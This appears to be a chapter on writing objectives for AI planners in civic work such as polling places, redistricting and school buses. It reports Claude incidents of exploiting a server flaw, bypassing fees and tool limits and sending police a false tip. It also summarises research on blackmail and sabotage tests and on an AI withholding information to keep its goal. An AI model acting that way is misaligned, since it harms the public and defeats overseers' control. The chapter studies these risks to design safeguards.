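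### Working around restrictions

When planning software pursues its objective too far, the usual remedy is to add constraints. Conventional optimization software enforces these reliably. If the program requires every district to be within 1 percent of equal population, it rejects any map with a district outside that range. An AI agent that uses websites and other software may instead try to get around a restriction.

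On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

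Two of the cases are close to what civic planning software might do. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Planning software that needed property or traffic records could face the same barrier. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Planning software with a similarly open-ended task and access to official forms might file an application that nobody had approved.

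The report is weaker evidence of how common the incidents are. Rijo notes that it gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs that included one, so "often" can describe only the cases Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. The cases also don't show that a higher score led to a worse result overall, but they do show that a written limit on an agent may not work like a constraint in an optimization program.

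Software-enforced barriers seem to hold better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal tests. In tests run inside the company's isolation software, researchers found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models did use mistakes that staff had made in setting up the isolation, but they did not compromise any outside system.

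### Which civic cases meet the conditions

Existing plans often waste resources, so an optimizer can raise its score without harming anything the objective omits. Suppose the city in the budget example had started with $4 million for roads, $4 million for buses, $12 million for parks and $10 million lost to poor planning. A better planner could raise roads and buses to $9 million each without cutting parks, and residents' benefit would rise from 5.26 to 6.88. Further gains would then have to come from the parks budget. Stephanopoulos's finding that districting criteria seldom conflict suggests that many states could still improve their maps on some criteria without making them worse on others.

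In Boston, better routes alone let the school district run fewer buses without lengthening the average ride. Further savings required changing school start times, which meant disrupting families' routines, and the objective gave those routines little or no weight.

The MIT team's software could do more because the district let it change start times as well as routes, not because it had more computing power. Once a planner has found the best plan, more power changes nothing. On the road with 1,000 voters, even the most advanced AI would choose km 0 to minimize the average trip. It could do something new only if the county also let it close roads, redraw precincts or decide who may vote by mail.

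Polling places could meet all the conditions even if the objective were simply distance. In the county with 12 voting machines, a planner told only to shorten trips would open as many sites as possible, up to 12 with one machine each. If each machine stayed as busy as before and voters arrived at a steady rate, the average wait would rise from about 2 minutes to 20, because a voter in line at one site can't use a free machine at another. Whether voters would be worse off depends on how much travel they saved. Requiring a minimum number of machines per site would keep the planner from spreading them so thinly, but someone would have to foresee the problem to add that rule.

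| Objective | Omitted good | Does it compete with the score? | How far can it fall? | Fit with the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston's start times | Stable family routines | Yes, once routes are efficient | Changes of over two hours | Close |
| Louisville's bus plan | Spare time between trips | Yes, for drivers' time | Until most buses run late | Close |
| Polling sites by distance alone | Short lines | Yes, for machines and staff | Very far without a minimum per site | Close |
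| Utah's zero-bias test | The smaller party's seat in a typical year | Usually, given where voters live | One seat of four | Partial |
| Most compact districts | Proportional seats | Mainly near the frontier | Zero seats at worst | Poor |

Even the close cases do not prove that stronger optimization made people worse off. Boston never used its schedule, so nobody could weigh the disruption it would have caused against the sleep teenagers would have gained. Louisville's plan also had problems with bad data, missing students and late delivery, any of which could have delayed buses under a less ambitious plan. In Utah, a person drew the disputed map by hand.

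Mexico comes closest to a test of the third premise, because its electoral institute used much stronger software in 2017 than in 2013. The computer's first plan had the best score in far more states in 2017, but the institute set most of those plans aside, which it had not done in 2013. This would be expected if the stronger software had begun to sacrifice things the formula omitted, such as communities the parties wanted to keep together. But the institute had also given the parties a new power to override the score, and they may have used it for their own advantage. Running both programs on the same states and counting how many communities each one split would distinguish between the two explanations.

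## Writing objectives for more capable planners

A county clerk might ask an AI agent to "cut our polling places from 60 to 45 without making it harder to vote". With conventional software, an analyst would turn that request into a formula, someone else would gather the data, and staff would carry out the plan. An agent can do all three jobs. It might take "harder" to mean a longer average drive, count only the people who voted last time, and email the owners of 15 buildings to cancel their bookings. The clerk might never learn of these choices.

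Passing work between people also leaves a record. Auditors could reconstruct how Louisville's bus plan went wrong partly because the district and its contractor had exchanged a spreadsheet of assumptions. An agent that does all the work itself may leave no such record unless its instructions require one.

### From a sentence to a formula

*SemOPT* (2026) describes the translation as a chain from ordinary language to a mathematical model, then to solver code. Mistakes in the model are hard to spot because the code may run without errors while solving the wrong problem. *NLData2Opt* (2026), which tested language models on such tasks, found that they produced working programs more often than correct answers.

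The formula for the clerk's request, for example, needs one rule that allows at most 45 open sites and another that assigns voters only to open sites. If the agent omits the second rule, the program will close 15 sites, keep assigning voters to them, and report that nobody has to travel farther. If the agent writes "at least 45" instead of "at most 45", the program will keep all 60 open, because more sites mean shorter trips. *Optimization and Constraint Modeling using LLMs with a Retrieval Augmented Generation Process* (2026) lists missing constraints, confusion between minimizing and maximizing, and invented variables among the known weaknesses of language models.

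According to *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026), errors in a formula tend to affect only a few of its variables, constraints or objectives. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) therefore scores each component separately, and tests this approach on four problems with GPT-5, LLaMA and DeepSeek. A county's reviewers could also check a formula one component at a time.

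Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the clerk's request has no single correct formula. The average trip, the longest trip and the Kolm-Pollak score are all reasonable measures of "harder to vote", and using one instead of another may change which sites close. Even a better model can't determine from the request which measure the clerk means, though it can flag the ambiguity for the clerk to resolve.

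The county could also have several agents write the formula separately, then compare the resulting plans. If the plans differ, the request probably needs clearer wording. Agreement would be less informative, because models trained on similar text may all assume that the average is what matters.

### Two agents bargain over a map

Opposing sides could bargain instead of agreeing on an objective. In *Agentmandering* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two language-model agents do this, one instructed to seek an advantage for Democrats and the other for Republicans. In each round, ReCom, the map-drawing program that experts also use to build ensembles, produces 100 possible maps of the remaining territory. One agent chooses a map, and the other picks one district from it, which becomes final. The agents then swap roles and repeat until they have divided the whole state.

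The researchers tested this on seven swing states. In Pennsylvania, the agents' map put 34.8 percent of residents in districts that their preferred party lost, compared with 36.1 percent under the enacted map and about 37 percent under maps from four conventional programs. The agents' maps did better than the enacted ones on this measure in six of the seven states.

But the measure, which the researchers call unfairness, rewards packing. Suppose Democrats have half the vote in a state with four districts of equal turnout.

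| Democratic vote by district (%) | Democratic seats | Voters whose party lost | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 35, 35, 35 | 1 | 27.5% | 0 |
| 60, 60, 40, 40 | 2 | 40% | 0 |

The first map packs Democrats into one district and scores better on the study's unfairness measure. Both maps get the same bias score, because that score averages the parties' margins across districts instead of counting seats. The study therefore doesn't show that bargaining produces fair maps. Its finding that language models bargain better than simple rules has the same weakness, since it also relies on the unfairness measure.

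Li and colleagues also report that the scores hardly varied between runs. Agents following simple rules produced similarly stable scores, so the stability is mostly due to the bargaining procedure. But the reported stability is hard to believe. In a repeat test on Pennsylvania, the average population deviation over ten runs differed from the average over 50 runs by more than 300 times the standard deviation reported for either set, and runs that varied so little could not have produced such different averages.

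Changing the agents' language model made little difference, although unfairness rose slightly when one party's model was much more capable than the other's. Before the bargaining starts, someone still has to decide who gets an agent and set the rules for the candidate maps, and Utah's experts could not agree on those rules. A community that neither party cares about would have no one to bargain for it, much like the Indigenous communities in Mexico that could not submit plans.

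### Treating the formula as evidence

A planner could also treat a formula as evidence of what people want rather than a complete statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The engineer tests it only on dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the formula doesn't cover. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive into the lava. A more careful robot would reason that adding a penalty for lava wouldn't have changed its behavior in any of the tests, so the engineer may well have wanted that penalty.

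The method assumes that the chance of a designer choosing a particular formula is proportional to

e^(β*V*)

where *V* is how well the resulting behavior serves the designer's true goal in the test setting, and β is how good the designer is at writing formulas. Working backward from the formula gives a range of possible goals. The robot then picks the action with the best worst case across that range.

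Suppose a county tested its formula, the shortest average trip, in suburbs where everyone drives. An agent now has to pick a site in a neighborhood where many people take the bus. Site X has an average trip of 1.0 km but no bus stop, while site Y has an average trip of 1.5 km and a stop outside. X is better if officials care only about distance, but they might consider the missing stop as bad as an extra 0.8 km, which would make X equivalent to a 1.8 km trip. The suburban tests are consistent with both goals. An agent that averages the distances under the two goals picks X, at 1.4 km against 1.5 km for Y, while an agent that minimizes the worst case picks Y, at 1.5 km against 1.8 km for X.

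In simulations where lava covered 5 percent of the ground, the method kept the robot out of the lava much more often than the literal formula did. Both did worse when the robot relied on software that sorted terrain into known types. The software could mistake lava for the target, so the literal formula could score it as the target, and the sorting also made the designer's goal harder to infer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the designers treat staying put as the neutral option, the robot also tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. A planner built this way might keep existing polling places by default, even where they serve some voters badly. The method's simple model of designers' errors also ignores systematic bias. If officials left a group of voters out on purpose, an agent that inferred the officials'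 true goal would leave that group out too.

The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. This may be what helps a county most, because its agent could ask about the bus stop before choosing either site.

### Instructions with planned gaps

Lawyers have long worked with instructions that can't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every case, because drafting takes effort, or because nobody could check whether a condition had been met. Sometimes they leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or have a court decide once they know more.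 Law and custom fill in much of what a contract leaves out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for reasons similar to those that leave contracts incomplete, and that designers should plan for this. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and also considers a complete contract infeasible.

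For a civic planner, this means listing the open questions and naming the person who will answer them. Louisville's school district did the first half when it put question marks after its estimates of stop times, but it made nobody responsible for resolving them. Requiring the planner to use the more cautious figure until a named official decided would have kept the contractor from substituting shorter times.

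This approach works only if the agent recognizes gaps. Today's language models have learned a great deal about law and custom, but they won't necessarily follow it. An agent may also have an incentive to hide a gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that predicts people will rewrite its goal might withhold information to keep the current one. The official who fills the gaps gains power over the plan, so the public needs to know who that official is.

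### Choosing at random among good plans

If the best-scoring plan is the one most likely to exploit an error in the score, a planner could avoid always choosing it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The planner starts with ordinary plans, such as those staff might draw, keeps the best-scoring 10 percent and picks one at random.

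Suppose staff are equally likely to pick any of 1,000 plans, and one plan has a flaw that the score doesn't measure but that would stop 5,000 people from voting. Staff would pick that plan one time in 1,000, so on average 5 people would be kept from voting. If the flaw also gives the plan the top score, an optimizer will always pick it and stop all 5,000 from voting. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 plans will pick it one time in 100, which would keep an average of 50 people from voting.

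A planner that draws from the top share *q* of ordinary plans makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the ordinary plans, or ten times for the top 10 percent.

This bound counts only harms. Suppose half of the staff's plans do 100 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured good, so they seem harmless on average. If the harmful half score better, a quantilizer that draws from the top half will do 100 units of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that the guarantee weakens as the possible unmeasured good grows, and disappears if that good has no limit.

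Carey also tested the method on three simulated games with flawed scores. In all three, quantilizers did better than programs that maximized the score, but they did clearly better than plain imitation of human players in only one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from staying close to what people do.

Training an AI system to quantilize is an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on a Forethought newsletter. A county could avoid this problem by generating plans with ordinary software and choosing one at random. The county would still have to decide what counts as an ordinary plan, and if staff had neglected a neighborhood for years, their usual plans would probably neglect it too.

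Officials would also have to accept the first draw. If they drew 100 times from the top 100 plans and kept the best-scoring result, they would end up with the flawed plan 63 percent of the time. A county that quantilizes also can't promise to adopt any better-scoring plan that residents submit, as in Mexico's contest, because residents could beat most of the plans it draws.

### Giving reasons as well as rules

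Conventional optimization software can use only the formula it is given, but a language model can also read the reason for a rule and apply it to cases the rule doesn't cover. An agent told to keep waits at polling places under 30 minutes might accept 29 minutes everywhere. If the county adds that the limit exists because people on short breaks give up and leave, the agent might aim for shorter waits at a polling place beside a factory.

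Anthropic uses reasons in training its Claude models. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) publicly describes the values and behavior the company wants, and the company tries to keep its other training consistent with that document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

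| Additional training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, with examples of Claude behaving well | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with Claude reasoning about its values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which Claude advises people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations looked least like the tests, yet they worked best and improved behavior in a broader audit. Training a model on situations like the tests raised its test scores but did not improve its behavior in separate audits. Officials who evaluate an agent should therefore keep some test cases secret from the vendor.

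This is good evidence that reasons help in training, but a county usually writes instructions for a model that someone else has trained, and the experiments didn't test whether reasons help there. They also used older, smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues caution that even a perfect score on their tests would not rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because one kind of training can generalize better than another and still not generalize far enough. The county should treat written reasons as a supplement to hard limits.

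Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The agent's account of how it chose a plan may therefore be incomplete, so the county will need a log of what it did.

### Whose preferences count

Anthropic wrote Claude's principles, and a county's voters might have written different ones. *Pluralistic alignment* is the aim of building AI systems that can serve people with different values instead of fitting everyone to a single set. A pluralistic planner could show which plan is best by each group's standards, or let each town set its own weights.

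This suits civic planning because people have legitimate disagreements that better data won't resolve. A planner that averaged everyone's answers might recommend a plan that hardly anyone wanted, and officials would not see that people had disagreed. If the planner shows the disagreement, officials have to acknowledge who loses under each plan.

The main objection is that learning people's preferences doesn't settle how much weight each person's preferences should get. In the earlier road example, 600 voters live at km 0, 300 at km 2 and 100 at km 10. Even if an agent knows for certain that everyone wants the polling place at their own door, its choice depends on how it combines those preferences. If it follows the majority, it picks km 0. If it averages the preferred locations, it picks km 1.6. If it gives each settlement one vote and takes the middle choice, it picks km 2. If it minimizes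 the longest trip, it picks km 5.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work in economics showing that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue, so any such measure will conflict with some people's values.

A pluralistic agent only has to present the options, but somebody still decides which groups get an option of their own. Pluralistic methods can also give people better information for choosing among the options, but the county can open only one site, and someone with public authority has to choose it.

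### A specification for closing 15 polling places

Suppose the clerk's county expects 54,000 voters on Election Day, each of whom takes 6 minutes to vote. It has 540 machines and a 13-hour day, but it can recruit enough poll workers for only 45 sites. The average site will have to serve 1,200 voters instead of 900.

If the county spreads all 540 machines across the 45 sites in proportion to turnout, they will be busy 77 percent of the time. With the same rush hours as in the example of two precincts sharing 12 machines, the wait at the end of a rush will be about 21 minutes, ignoring random delays. If the county instead stores the 135 machines from the closed sites, demand will reach 103 percent of the remaining machines' capacity, and the wait after the morning rush will rise to 68 minutes. An agent told only to close 15 sites and keep trips short could choose either plan, because both meet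 those objectives equally well.

The specification below is meant to prevent this and other failures. Its numbers are illustrative, and election law would determine some of them.

| Part | Instruction | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose 45 sites, because the county can staff only 45. Keep voting as easy as possible, especially for people who already find it hard. Further savings are not a goal. | The agent cuts costs at voters' expense, as Louisville's bus plan did when fewer buses became the aim. |
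| People counted | Count all registered voters when measuring travel. For machines, use the highest turnout in the last three comparable elections. | Long lines reduce turnout, which then justifies fewer machines. |
| Measures | Minimize the Kolm-Pollak score for travel time, with ε = 1, using the transport people actually have. Simulate waits, and count anyone who gives up as waiting two hours. | A good average hides very long trips, or lines look shorter because voters left. |
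| Limits | At each site, 99 percent of voters wait no more than 30 minutes, even if turnout is 10 percent above forecast. No trip grows by more than 15 minutes. Every site has step-free access, and all 540 machines stay in use. | The agent sacrifices whatever the travel score omits. |
| Forbidden trades | Never remove voters from the data or use party data to improve the score. Never add more than 5 minutes to the average trip of voters without cars, whatever others gain. | The agent drops awkward cases, helps a party or puts the burden on one group. |
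| Required alternatives | Also show the current 60 sites, the best plan with 50, the plans with the lowest average and shortest longest trip, and one drawn by lot from the top tenth of ordinary plans. | A choice between values looks like a calculation, or nobody questions a flawed top plan. |
| Disclosure | Publish the formula, data, code and a log of the agent's actions. Report results by neighborhood and racial group. Mail voters their old and proposed sites, with travel times. | People can't check the formula, as in Idaho, or learn too late what it means for them, as in Boston. |
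| Appeal period | Take comments on the formula for 30 days before running it, then objections to the draft plan for 45 days. The election board must answer in writing and may change the formula. Finish 90 days before the election. | Appeals correct individual errors but can't change the criteria. |
| Stopping conditions | Work on copies of the data. Do not contact anyone, cancel a booking, submit a form or bypass a fee or login. Stop and ask if data are missing, a rule is unclear or no plan meets every limit. | The agent guesses, relaxes a limit or acts without approval. |

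The last stopping condition would apply immediately. With turnout 10 percent above forecast, the wait at the end of a rush would be about 35 minutes even if the agent divided the machines perfectly, so no choice of 45 sites can meet the 30-minute limit with 540 machines. The agent has to report this conflict, whereas one free to relax the rules might drop the allowance for high turnout and deliver a plan that seemed to comply. The board can then rent about 20 more machines (somewhat more to allow for random delays), find more staff so that voting goes faster, or publicly accept a longer wait.

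The county should use its computer systems, as well as written instructions, to limit what the agent can do. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in several incidents, which the company attributed in August 2026 partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Canceling a booking would be much harder for an agent without the password to the booking system, however it interpreted its instructions.

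The number of polling sites, set at 45, probably affects voters more than any weight in the formula, and the agent has no authority to change it. The specification therefore also requires plans with 50 and 60 sites. If five more sites would spare several thousand people a long trip, residents could ask the county to pay poll workers more.

The appeal periods would be too long if a school flooded the week before the election. The board could approve a backup for each site in advance and name an official who may switch to it. It should also have poll workers record how long voters wait and how many leave without voting on Election Day, and reopen the plan if the results are much worse than the simulation predicted.
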